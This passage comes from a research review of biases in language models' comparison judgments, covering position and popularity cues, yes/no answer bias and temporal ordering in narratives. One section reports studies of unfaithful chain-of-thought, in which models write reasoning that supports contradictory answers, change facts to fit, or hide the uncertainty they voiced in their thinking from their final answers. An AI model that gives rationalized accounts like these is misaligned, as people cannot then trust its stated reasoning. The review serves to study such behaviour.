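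Order was the strongest surface cue, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and in most of the small and medium-sized models it mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for association. Having the right numbers mattered more in larger models, with ratios of around 1.5 for the largest. The balancing controls only for the cues that Lehmann and colleagues measured, and an unmeasured cue could more easily explain the small effects of popularity and association than the large effect of order.

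Position bias can also vary greatly within one model, depending on the quantity being compared. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2 32B at the end of the first stage of its training. When they asked which of two universities had more students, the model chose the first name in both orders for 37.2% of pairs and the right university in both orders for 53.2%. When they asked about the areas of countries, it chose the first name in both orders for 8.2% of pairs and the right country in both orders for 78.1%.

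### Predicting a model's choices from surface cues

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choices without using the true values. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on popularity, association and the model's general preference for the first or second name. Its average accuracy ranged from 59% for Llama3-1B to 70% for OLMo2-7B. It reached 81% for OLMo2-7B's choices between countries.

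These cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. For the larger models, the numbers usually predicted better. The comparison slightly favours the cues, because the classifier was trained on a sample of each model's choices and could pick up its position bias, whereas predictions from the numbers had no such advantage. Llama3-1B's low score doesn't mean it was unbiased, because many of its answers followed neither the cues nor its numbers.

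Lehmann and colleagues examined when models use their numbers by looking at questions where the cues and the numbers pointed to different items. If a model estimates two rivers at 3,000 and 300 kilometres, even rough estimates are enough to choose between them. The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their numbers when the estimates were far apart. On a logarithmic scale, the average difference between the two estimates was 0.79 standard deviations larger when these models followed their numbers than when they followed the cues, compared with only 0.04 for the 1-billion-parameter models. The larger models were also more likely to follow their numbers when they were accurate.

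An earlier experiment found a similar effect of distance without asking for numbers. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 whether one animal was "bigger" or "smaller" than another. GPT-3 gave the right answer a higher probability when the animals differed more in size. For two of the three sets of animals, they chose names of similar frequency, so word frequency is unlikely to explain the result there.

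### Writing out the reasoning first

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the tests on the three Qwen3 models with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, the effects of order, popularity and association became negligible. In Qwen3-1.7B, order still had a strong effect, and the effects of popularity and association hardly changed.

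The models' choices disagreed with their estimates more often than would be expected if they had simply recalled both numbers and compared them, partly because the numbers in their reasoning often differed from their earlier estimates. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put the Breg river at 120 kilometres and the Krka at 76. When asked which was shorter, it guessed around 30 for the Breg and 70 for the Krka in its reasoning, and correctly chose the Breg (the true lengths are 49 and 73). The internal consistency score counts this as a contradiction, although the choice agrees with the numbers in the reasoning.

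In many other reasoning texts, the answer seemed to be settled before any numbers appeared, and the numbers served only to support it. Some contained no reasoning, and others ran past the limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) without reaching an answer.

### Why low-end words might be harder

One possible reason for the polarity gap is linguistic marking. "How tall is John?" is neutral about John's height, but "How short is John?" suggests that he is short, so linguists call "short" the marked member of the pair. Some analyse it as containing a hidden negation, roughly "not tall", which would make it more complex than "tall". "Which river is shorter?" might then be harder for a model because it involves an extra step. Or "shorter" might wrongly suggest that both rivers are short, in which case the gap should be larger for pairs of very long rivers than for pairs of streams.

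Another possibility is that models have seen low-end words less often. Hénot-Mortier (2025), in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, found that across 107 pairs of English adjectives, the positive member was generally more frequent than its opposite in a large collection of web text. Some of this difference comes from words with several meanings, such as "just" and "well". Because marked words tend to be rarer, the effects of marking and frequency are difficult to separate.

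Hénot-Mortier tested language models on a related asymmetry in how people understand negation. "He is not tall" usually suggests that he is fairly short, whereas "He is not short" suggests less strongly that he is fairly tall. Sentences like "He is not tall. She too is short" should therefore seem more natural than "He is not short. She too is tall". GPT-2, BERT and XLNet gave the first kind a higher probability, but RoBERTa showed no significant difference in the expected direction.

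Word frequency seems to largely explain GPT-2's result. If the model had drawn the same inference as people, the difference should have appeared at the second adjective. It came mainly from the first, because GPT-2 generally gave lower probabilities to negative adjectives, which are rarer. Frequency did not explain BERT's result in the same way. In a separate test of logical inference, a version of DeBERTa showed the expected pattern, but its scores also rose with the frequency of the adjective in the conclusion.

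Another explanation Hénot-Mortier considered is that models break some negative adjectives into more pieces. This was true of pairs such as "lucky" and "unlucky" but generally not of pairs such as "tall" and "short", so it is unlikely to explain why "shorter" is harder than "longer". These experiments used negated adjectives and older models than those Lehmann and colleagues tested. They make word frequency a plausible cause of the polarity gap but don't test it directly.

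The gap could also come from popularity. If a model always chose the more popular river, it would get 61% of the "longer" questions right and 39% of the "shorter" ones, a gap of 22 points. For chemical elements the gap would reverse, because always choosing the more popular element would get 24% of the questions asking for the larger value right and 76% of those asking for the smaller. For buildings there would be no gap. Lehmann and colleagues plot the gap for each attribute but do not compare it with these percentages.

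However, a model can use popularity without ignoring the comparison word. It might treat fame as a sign of length, choosing the more popular river when asked for the longer one and the less popular river when asked for the shorter. It would then be right 61% of the time on both versions, with no polarity gap. The balanced results suggest that models do this at least some of the time. Those results combine high-end and low-end prompts, which should roughly cancel the effect of always choosing the popular item, yet popularity still had a ratio above 1.

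Word association could produce a gap if writers describe large items more often than small ones. Many texts call Everest the highest mountain, but few discuss which mountain is the lowest. A model may therefore have an association that helps it answer "higher" questions but no comparable one for "lower" questions. The association score can't test this because it combines high-end and low-end words into one number. Scoring them separately would show whether the gap is smaller for items known for being small, such as Vatican City.

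None of these results shows which explanation is right, and a gap that shrinks with model size is compatible with all of them. A more decisive test would use invented rivers and state their lengths in the prompt. Popularity and existing associations with the names could not affect the answers, so any remaining gap would have to come from the comparison words or from the way models handle the numbers. Changing "less populous" to the more common "smaller" for the same items would test the effect of word frequency more directly.

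### Popularity and order during training

Chan and colleagues followed OLMo-2 models through training to study how popularity comes to influence comparisons. They checked whether the frequency of each name in the training text, its position in the question, or the true values best predicted the models' choices. France, for example, appears about three times as often as Brazil but has a much smaller area, so a model that relies on frequency will choose France when asked which country is larger.

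The influences usually appeared in the same order, with frequency first, then position, and finally the true values. For country areas, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never got past the position stage. The true values became important for the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens of training text, and for the 13-billion-parameter model only after about a trillion.

Chan and colleagues also asked the 32-billion-parameter model for the smaller item on nine attributes. At the earliest point they tested, frequency was the best predictor of its choices on eight of the nine. Because the more frequent item is usually the wrong answer, they conclude that the model was following frequency rather than using early knowledge of the task. But they measured only how much frequency helps to predict a choice, and a model that consistently chose the rarer item could score just as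 highly. Reporting whether the model chose the more frequent or the rarer item would strengthen the evidence.

The researchers tested the cause more directly by training small models of 163 million parameters on altered text. When they chose text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the early influence of frequency was much weaker, and the models learned to compare countries' areas and economic output sooner. In models trained on text with the usual uneven frequencies, the influence faded, but even late in training they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

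A similar bias can affect facts unrelated to size. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but has difficulty recognising that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego.

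## Yes-or-no comparisons asked in four forms

Changing "Which river is longer?" to "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" turns the answer from a name into Yes or No, so a model's bias toward one of those words can affect the result. Arcuschin and colleagues used yes-or-no comparisons to study whether a model's written reasoning is what produces its answer. Models sometimes answered No to a question and No again when the two items were swapped, giving plausible reasoning each time.

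### Four questions about Lota and Buffalo

Each pair of items appears in four questions, two with a high-end word and two with a low-end word. One of the examples compares the areas of Lota, in Chile, and Buffalo, in New York State. The table gives the correct answers and those of three imaginary models, each with a single fault:

| Question | Correct answer | Always says No | Ignores the comparison word | Ignores item order |
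|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does Lota have a larger area than Buffalo? | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 2. Does Buffalo have a larger area than Lota? | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Does Lota have a smaller area than Buffalo? | Yes | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |
| 4. Does Buffalo have a smaller area than Lota? | No | No | Yes (wrong) | No |

All three models get two of the four questions right, so accuracy cannot tell them apart.

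Real models mix these faults, but the four questions still allow a tester to separate them. If y₁ to y₄ are the shares of Yes answers to the four questions, then

- answer bias is B = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄)/4 − ½
- the effect of ignoring the comparison word is W = (y₂ + y₄ − y₁ − y₃)/2
- the effect of ignoring item order is O = (y₁ + y₂ − y₃ − y₄)/2.

B, W and O are all 0 for a model that is always right. The model that always answers No has B = −½, the one that ignores the comparison word has W = 1, and the one that ignores item order has O = 1. In each case the other two values are 0.

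Arcuschin and colleagues pair the questions by argument swap, question 1 with question 2 and question 3 with question 4, and look for pairs in which a model is much more accurate on one question than on the other. The difference in accuracy is y₂ − (1 − y₁) = 2B + O for the "larger" pair and 2B − O for the "smaller" pair. Neither difference contains W, so the test cannot detect a model that ignores only the comparison word. Such a model gets both "larger" questions right and both "smaller" questions wrong, so its accuracy is the same within each pair. Pairing the same answers by antonym swap would reveal the fault, because the model answers No to questions 1 and 3 and Yes to questions 2 and 4.

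### Removing ambiguous questions

The questions cover 29 sets of facts, including the lengths of books, the release dates of films, the lifetimes of historical figures and the locations of places. Arcuschin and colleagues chose obscure items to make the questions hard. They kept an item only if a web search found at least two sources for it, and a pair only if its two values differed by 5% to 25% of the full range.

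ChatGPT-4o then filtered out ambiguous questions in two steps. It first checked whether each question had more than one reading, then whether giving the same answer to both questions in a pair would be a contradiction. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised the filter over five rounds. This left 4,834 pairs, or 9,668 questions, half with the answer Yes and half No.

In a 2025 workshop version of the paper, Arcuschin and colleagues reported the contradictions they were looking for in 16.3% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. In the 2026 version, they reported 1.84%, 0.49% and 0.37%, and attributed the general fall in rates to their improved filter.

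To estimate how much ambiguity remained, one of the researchers judged a sample of pairs without knowing the filter's results. Of the 300 sampled pairs that had passed the filter, the researcher found 2% ambiguous (95% confidence interval: 0.9% to 4.3%).

### When a pair counts as unfaithful

Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before giving its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues call a pair "unfaithful" if it meets three conditions:

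1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. This means that at least 15 of its 20 answers are the same.
2. Its answers to the whole group of questions with the same property and comparison word lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points from an even split.
3. The question it gets wrong more often is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

Suppose a model says Yes nine times out of ten when asked whether Buffalo has the larger area, and seven times out of ten when asked whether Lota does. Its accuracy is 90% on the first question and 30% on the second. This pair counts toward the reported rates if the model says Yes to 58% of all "larger area" questions, but not if it says Yes to only 42%, although the contradiction is just as large. The reported rates therefore leave out contradictions that do not match a model's overall tendency to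 say Yes or No.

The test covered 15 frontier models of 2024 and 2025, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times for its different thinking settings. It also included Llama 3.1 70B, a pretrained model without further training to follow instructions. These are the rates for ten of the sixteen:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
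| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rate, 0.04%, represents only two pairs. It is low partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 1,024 tokens of thinking, gave no clear Yes or No at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, but the model sometimes made up reasons for an answer instead.

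Ambiguity could explain much of the result for the models with the lowest rates. An estimated 2% of pairs are ambiguous, and nine of the sixteen models have unfaithfulness rates below 2%. Two of the paper's examples may themselves be ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 64,000 tokens, said both that Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida. The Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 27 square kilometres, while the English one gives 59. DeepSeek R1 denied that Carson City was north of Cape May County and also denied the reverse. Carson City is north of the county's main latitude but south of its northern tip.

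The higher rates are harder to explain this way. Arcuschin and colleagues made 2,650 new pairs of places that differed in latitude but had almost the same longitude, or the other way round, so that "south of" or "east of" had a clearer meaning. GPT-4o-mini was still unfaithful on 9.06% of these pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.72%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no unfaithful pairs. Allowing models to answer "N/A" cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on the original questions to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%.

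Chance also explains some of the flagged pairs. When the researchers collected 100 answers per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of about 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

### Switched arguments and altered facts

A model's written reasoning can support contradictory answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered No 198 times out of 200, usually noting that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered No 126 times out of 200. Many of these wrong answers included the claim that "south of" had no real meaning for places on different continents, which did not appear in its answers to the first question.

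In other cases the argument stays the same but the facts change. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the novels *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*, and always put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it put that book at more than 800 pages in seven of ten answers. When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages in all ten. The different page counts allowed it to answer Yes to both questions.

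Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking did much the same with the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before or after it depending on the question. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model gave years from 1987 to 2013 with thinking on, and said it had no specific information with thinking off. It mentioned its uncertainty in 32% of its thinking about the comparison but never in its final answers.

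A reader who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to suspect it. Reversing the question shows that something missing from the written reasoning affects the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, since a model could settle on the right answer both times and then write a justification for it.

### Did the wording change what the models recalled?

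Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards Yes or No from the start and write reasoning to fit, which they call "implicit post-hoc rationalization". They also consider an alternative explanation, that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. Asking whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal* might make the model more likely to recall a late date. If it then compares the two dates correctly, its reasoning accurately describes how it reached the answer, and the error is in the date it recalled.

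Switched arguments count against this explanation, because a model can switch arguments while using the same facts both times. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had switched arguments but no altered facts, and a median of 52% had altered facts but no switched arguments. The researchers regard the altered facts as suspicious too, because models often gave the correct figure for one question and a wrong one for its reverse. However, the same pattern would appear if one of the questions prompted the wrong figure.

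The rival explanation has not been ruled out for the most consistent models. All the unfaithful pairs from DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1,024 tokens involved altered facts, and few or none also had switched arguments. Another model sorted the pairs into these categories, and its agreement with a second judge was only moderate.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B answers Yes to a given type of question. The probe used the model's internal activations, recorded while the model read the question, before it wrote any reasoning. On types of fact left out of training, the best probe explained about 67% of the variation, so the lean towards Yes or No is partly present before the reasoning starts. Recall could still play a role, because the same activations could influence which facts the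 model retrieves. As a stronger test of cause, the researchers suggest altering the activations directly to see whether the answers change.

Answer bias can occur without recall, since GPT-4.1 leaned towards Yes in Jiang and Zhai's line-ups. Adding the true values to Arcuschin and colleagues' questions would show how many of the contradictions they found remain when models don't have to recall those values.

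*Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) ran a similar test with images. Models that handle both pictures and text answered 670 questions about whether two objects had the same colour or material, and then whether they were different. Their two answers contradicted each other on 31.4% of the questions. The contradictions fell to 3.4% when the models first described the objects without seeing the question and a fixed rule compared the descriptions. The rule has no answer bias, so this fall alone does not show what caused the contradictions. But when a text-only model call replaced the rule, contradictions still fell from 22.8% to 4.9% across seven models. The question's wording may have affected how the models interpreted the images, or clear written descriptions may have left less room for answer bias.

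### Do models prefer "No"?

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this tendency and reported a bias towards "No" instead. In the neutral version of the questions, which were about legal texts, the model chose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions used the wording "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

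In English, changing the neutral question to "Is this clause valid?" increased the number of answers equivalent to the second label by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. This increase may not be entirely due to a preference for "No", because the neutral question named the first label before the second, and position bias could have made models choose the first label more often.

The "disagree" question should settle the matter, because No there means that the clause is valid. All five models answered No to it less often than their neutral choices implied. Braun reports that No increased in four of the five, but that comparison is with how often the models had chosen the second label, "Void", although No now corresponds to the first. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had chosen the first label for 2,915 of the 3,394 English questions. If it were consistent, it would have answered No to the "disagree"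 version about that often, but it did so only 1,390 times.

Comparing "agree" directly with "disagree" avoids the neutral version altogether. A model without answer bias would say Yes to half of the two sets combined. Braun's English counts give these shares:

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree...?" | Yes to "Do you disagree...?" | Yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
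| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

On this measure, four of the models are biased towards "Yes" and GPT-4o has almost no bias. The results show that wording has a strong effect, but they do not establish a general preference for "No". Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Later work also finds that models differ in which answer they favour. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". Most models favoured one answer, some "Yes" and others "No". Because an average could hide this bias, Hasan and colleagues score each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer is Yes or on those whose answer is No, whichever is lower. A model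 that always answers No scores 0, however many of the correct answers are No. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

### Caution and a preference for "No"

A model can also answer No to both questions in a pair out of caution. If two rivers seem nearly equal in length, it may avoid affirming that either is longer. Swapping the arguments can't distinguish this caution from a preference for the word "No", because in both versions only Yes asserts a difference. Asking "Is it false that the Danube is longer than the Rhine?" would help, since a cautious model should answer Yes more often.

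Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used this kind of reversal on questions about whether to act. A typical question is whether using a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room. Each question has an evidence score from −3 to +3 for how much the tool would help, and the right answer is Yes when the score is above zero. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers to find the model's threshold, the score at which it would answer Yes half the time. A model with a threshold above zero answers Yes too rarely.

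They then asked questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" means that the person should use it. If d is the amount of evidence needed before a model recommends the tool and b is its tendency to answer "No", the threshold is d + b for the original wording and d − b for the reversed one. So d is half the sum of the two thresholds, and b is half their difference.

Gemma 2 27B and GLM-4-32B have nearly the same threshold on the original wording, 2.50 and 2.56. On the reversed wordings, Gemma's average threshold is 3.10, which gives a d of 2.80 and a b of −0.30. Its answers show caution about using tools and little tendency to favor "Yes" or "No". GLM's average threshold on the reversed wordings is −4.28, which gives a d of −0.86 and a b of 3.42, so its apparent caution is a tendency to answer "No". Because −4.28 is outside the range of the scores, its sign is more reliable than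 its size.

Of the 16 open models tested, GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models mainly preferred "No", and the other twelve remained cautious after this correction. Dong and colleagues did not test comparisons of two items, but their method would also work for them, using the difference between the two values as the evidence. A tester would have to word the reversed questions carefully, because Hasan and colleagues found that different wordings of the same negation, such as "incorrect" and "not correct", could change accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

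### Answer bias in newer models

Most evidence on models from 2026 comes from other kinds of question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured answer bias on arithmetic questions before any user had expressed an opinion. The bias was small, at 4.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.9 for GPT-5-mini.

Answer bias can be much larger on questions without a correct answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma, and separately whether they opposed it. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the options. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking leaned towards "No" by 0.91 when "yes" came first. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and the order of the options for 0.21.

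Some newer models seemed free of this bias until Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant "yes". Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no preference between the original words (an effect of −0.03), but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether affirming meant approving or opposing. A preference for affirming and a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled each other out. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting, but with thinking off, both the words and their order affected its answers.

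## "Before" and "after" in narratives

Questions about the order of events are harder to write and to mark than questions about length. To compare the lengths of two rivers, a model needs one number for each, but an event has both a start and an end, and a story often states neither.

Stories can also tell events out of order. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job application that "had actually been shortlisted in July", a fact the reader learns long after reading about the interview. A model that treats the order of telling as the order of events will place the interview before the shortlisting.

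Sometimes the text doesn't show which of two events started first. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), annotators label the order of two events by which started first, but they can also choose "simultaneous", "same event" or "too hard to tell". They must choose "too hard to tell" if their only evidence is that one event comes earlier in the text.

Finally, events can overlap, so "not before" does not mean "after". MATRES avoids most of this problem by comparing only the starts of events.

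### Thirteen ways to arrange two events

Allen's interval algebra, which the computer scientist James Allen published in 1983, treats each event as an interval with a start and an end. Any two intervals stand in exactly one of 13 relations, made up of six pairs of converses and "equals":

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| before | A ends before B starts | after |
| meets | A ends exactly when B starts | met by |
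| overlaps | A starts first and ends partway through B | overlapped by |
| starts | Both start together and A ends first | started by |
| during | A starts after B starts and ends before B ends | contains |
| finishes | Both end together and A starts later | finished by |
| equals | Both start together and end together | equals |

In 11 of the 13 relations, A is neither before nor after B, so the right answer to both questions is No. Asking which event started first leaves only three such cases, the relations in which A and B start together. Each event starts first in five of the other ten.

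The argument swap holds for every relation and its converse. For example, if A is during B, then B contains A.

Many models can apply these rules to abstract questions. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) gave models definitions of the relations and asked, for example, what relation y has to x if x overlaps y. Of the 33 model configurations tested, 22 answered correctly for all 13 relations.

Models can still apply one relation less accurately than its converse. Islakoglu and Kalo (2025), in *ChronoSense*, gave models the start and end years of two historical events and asked true-or-false questions about them, on which guessing would score 50%. Mixtral-8x7B answered 90% of the "before" questions correctly and 78% of the "after" questions. Phi-3-mini scored 76% on "before" and 57% on "after". GPT-4o did slightly better on "after" (96%) than on "before" (91%).

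### Finding every relation in a story

Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether models can work out these relations from a story that gives few dates. They wrote 360 English passages, mostly personal narratives set in Bangladesh, and labelled the relation between every pair of selected events. A typical passage has about 240 words and 17 events. Only 22 passages mention a year or a day of the month, so readers have to rely on verb tenses and phrases such as "two weeks after".

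Each model received a passage, a numbered list of its events and a definition of each relation. It then had to fill in a grid with one row and one column per event, so a passage with 17 events required 272 relations. Sakhawat and colleagues used the half above the diagonal for scoring, which gives the relation of each event to those later in the list. The other half covers the same pairs with the two events swapped.

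The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen3.7-Flash and the older Mistral-Nemo. They are cheap to run, and the whole experiment cost less than nine dollars. Mistral-Nemo produced almost no usable answers. These are the results for the other four:

| Model | Pairs answered | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on answered pairs | Pair accuracy (both directions right) |
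|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60.0% | 45.2% | 75.3% | 39.9% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.1% | 35.0% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| Gemini | 57.7% | 32.8% | 56.9% | 25.6% |
| Qwen | 34.5% | 20.2% | 58.5% | 12.8% |

The models lost many answers because they miscounted columns. If a row had one symbol too many or too few, the scoring program discarded the whole row and counted its relations as wrong. This happened mostly in passages with many events. DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini answered at least 96.8% of pairs in passages with 8 to 15 events, but GPT-6-Luna answered only 9.9% in passages with more than 40.

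"Before" is the right label for 60.7% of pairs, so always answering "before" would have scored higher than any of the models. When Sakhawat and colleagues recovered the parts of faulty rows that had only one possible reading, DeepSeek's accuracy rose to about the level of that baseline.

The main measure, macro-F1, gives less credit for always answering "before". It is the equally weighted average of a score from 0 to 1 for each relation, based on how many of that relation's cases the model found and how often it used the label correctly. DeepSeek scored 0.270, against 0.058 for always answering "before". It did best on "before" (0.65) and "after" (0.56). No model scored above 0.07 on "overlaps" or "overlapped by", although these make up only 2.5% of pairs.

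The labels used as correct answers are uncertain. The researchers did not measure how well annotators agree across the collection, so nobody knows how well a careful human reader would score. In 32 passages, the labels are that A meets B, B meets C and A meets C. This is impossible if B takes any time, because A must then end before C starts. Leaving out these passages raised the scores slightly but did not change the ranking.

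### Consistent answers that are wrong

Comparing the two halves of the grid shows how often a model contradicts itself. If it writes that the interview was after the application, it should also write that the application was before the interview. Where both answers were present, DeepSeek broke this rule in 0.3% of pairs, GPT-6-Luna in 6.4%, Gemini in 21.3% and Qwen in 37.6%.

A low contradiction rate is weaker evidence here than it would be with separate questions. The model writes both halves in one response, so it can fill in the second half by converting its earlier answers without going back to the story. DeepSeek almost never contradicted itself in this way, yet it was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs it answered.

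Sakhawat and colleagues also used a program that changed as few of each model's answers as possible to make all the relations fit on one timeline. This raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, almost entirely by filling in pairs the models had left blank. On pairs the models had answered, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points. Writing "before" in every blank worked better than the program, giving DeepSeek 70.2% accuracy instead of 59.1%.

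Most errors seem to come from misreading the story. In an average passage, 88.7% of the relations follow logically from two others. For example, if the application came before the interview and the interview came before the job offer, the application came before the offer. If models were bad at such inferences, they would often get the two starting relations right and the conclusion wrong. This happened in at most 4.4% of their errors on events two or more sentences apart. In most cases, the models didn't have the right relations to start from.

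### Narration order and list order

In 23.9% of the pairs labelled "before" or "after", the passage tells the later event first. All four models were less accurate on these pairs:

| Model | Accuracy when told in chronological order | Accuracy when told in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.543 | 0.415 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.436 | 0.282 |
| Gemini | 0.450 | 0.214 |
| Qwen | 0.257 | 0.175 |

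These figures count blanks as wrong. The models left far more blanks in large passages, and passages with more flashbacks differ in size from the others, so part of the difference in the figures could come from the format of the answers.

The order of the event list is another possible cause. The list and the story put events in the same order for 93.3% of all pairs. When a story tells the later event first, the list normally puts it first too. A model that ignored the story and assumed that the list was in chronological order would therefore make much the same errors as one that assumed the story was chronological.

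To separate the two, Sakhawat and colleagues used logistic regressions to model the odds of a right answer. They first controlled for the distance between the events and for the correct relation, and found no significant effect of narration order in any model. But this analysis could not have detected such an effect, because every question in the scored half of the grid is about how the earlier-listed event relates to the later-listed one. "After" is therefore correct exactly when the later event is listed first, so controlling for the correct relation also removes the effect of list order.

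They then fitted a model without the correct relation. If p is the probability of a right answer, it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂N + β₃LN + β₄D.

L is 1 if the list puts the later event first and 0 otherwise. N is defined the same way for the story, and D is the distance between the events, measured in sentences. The term β₃ measures whether the two misleading orders together do more harm than their separate effects would predict; e^β₃ is below 1 if they do and 1 if they don't.

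The estimate was 0.222 for DeepSeek, 0.200 for Qwen and 0.096 for Gemini, all significantly below 1. For GPT-6-Luna it was 0.473, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.152 to 1.473, so the result could be due to chance.

The effect is clearer in the accuracy on answered pairs. DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% when the story, the list, or both were in chronological order, and on 73.9% when neither was. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern and fell to 71.1%. A flashback therefore barely lowered these two models' accuracy as long as the list was in chronological order. Gemini depended much more on the list. When the list put the later event first, Gemini's accuracy was 37.5% or lower, whichever event the story told first.

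Even this analysis does not rule out a bias towards answering "before" as the explanation for the effect of list order. "After" is the right answer whenever the list puts the later event first, so a model with this bias would do badly on the same pairs as a model that treats list order as the order of events. The other half of the grid, where the right answers are reversed, could help distinguish the two explanations. There, a model that follows list order would write "after" for every pair, while one with a strong bias would still write "before". Sakhawat and colleagues do not report this comparison.

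Also, the two orders disagree in only about 8% of the "before" and "after" pairs that DeepSeek answered. Shuffling the event lists would provide many more such pairs without changing the stories.

Flashbacks are also difficult for models that process video. *NEST* (2026) tested seven such models on relations between events shown out of order, and five scored zero. The best, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, reached an F1 of 28.57%.

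### Reversed statements in a human experiment

People also find statements harder to process when the later event is mentioned first. In *Reversing Time and Size*, Brassil, Hyland and colleagues (2019) had 40 participants judge statements about the order of events and about size. If event A happened before event B, "A before B" keeps the original order and "B after A" reverses it. Participants were slower and less accurate on the reversed statements.

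The original and reversed statements, "A before B" and "B after A", express the same fact, so the experiment measured the extra effort of judging that fact in a different form. A person can take longer to judge "B after A" without contradicting an earlier answer.

Size statements such as "B bigger than A" showed the same effect. Brassil and colleagues conclude that the difficulty may come from reversing relations in general, not from something particular to time. However, "A before B" and "B after A" differ in both comparison word and order, so comparing them alone can't show which difference causes the difficulty.

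For a language model, the nearest equivalent of response time is the amount of reasoning it writes. When Cohn and Blackwell asked GPT-5.2 about points in time, it used almost the same average number of reasoning tokens on questions involving "earlier than" (67) as on those involving "later than" (66). These questions used abstract symbols and did not first show the events in order, so they do not test the effect that Brassil and colleagues found.

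### Asking the opposite question first

A contradiction between "before" and "after" can also help a model notice a mistake. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, used this idea to improve answers without further training. Their method has three steps:

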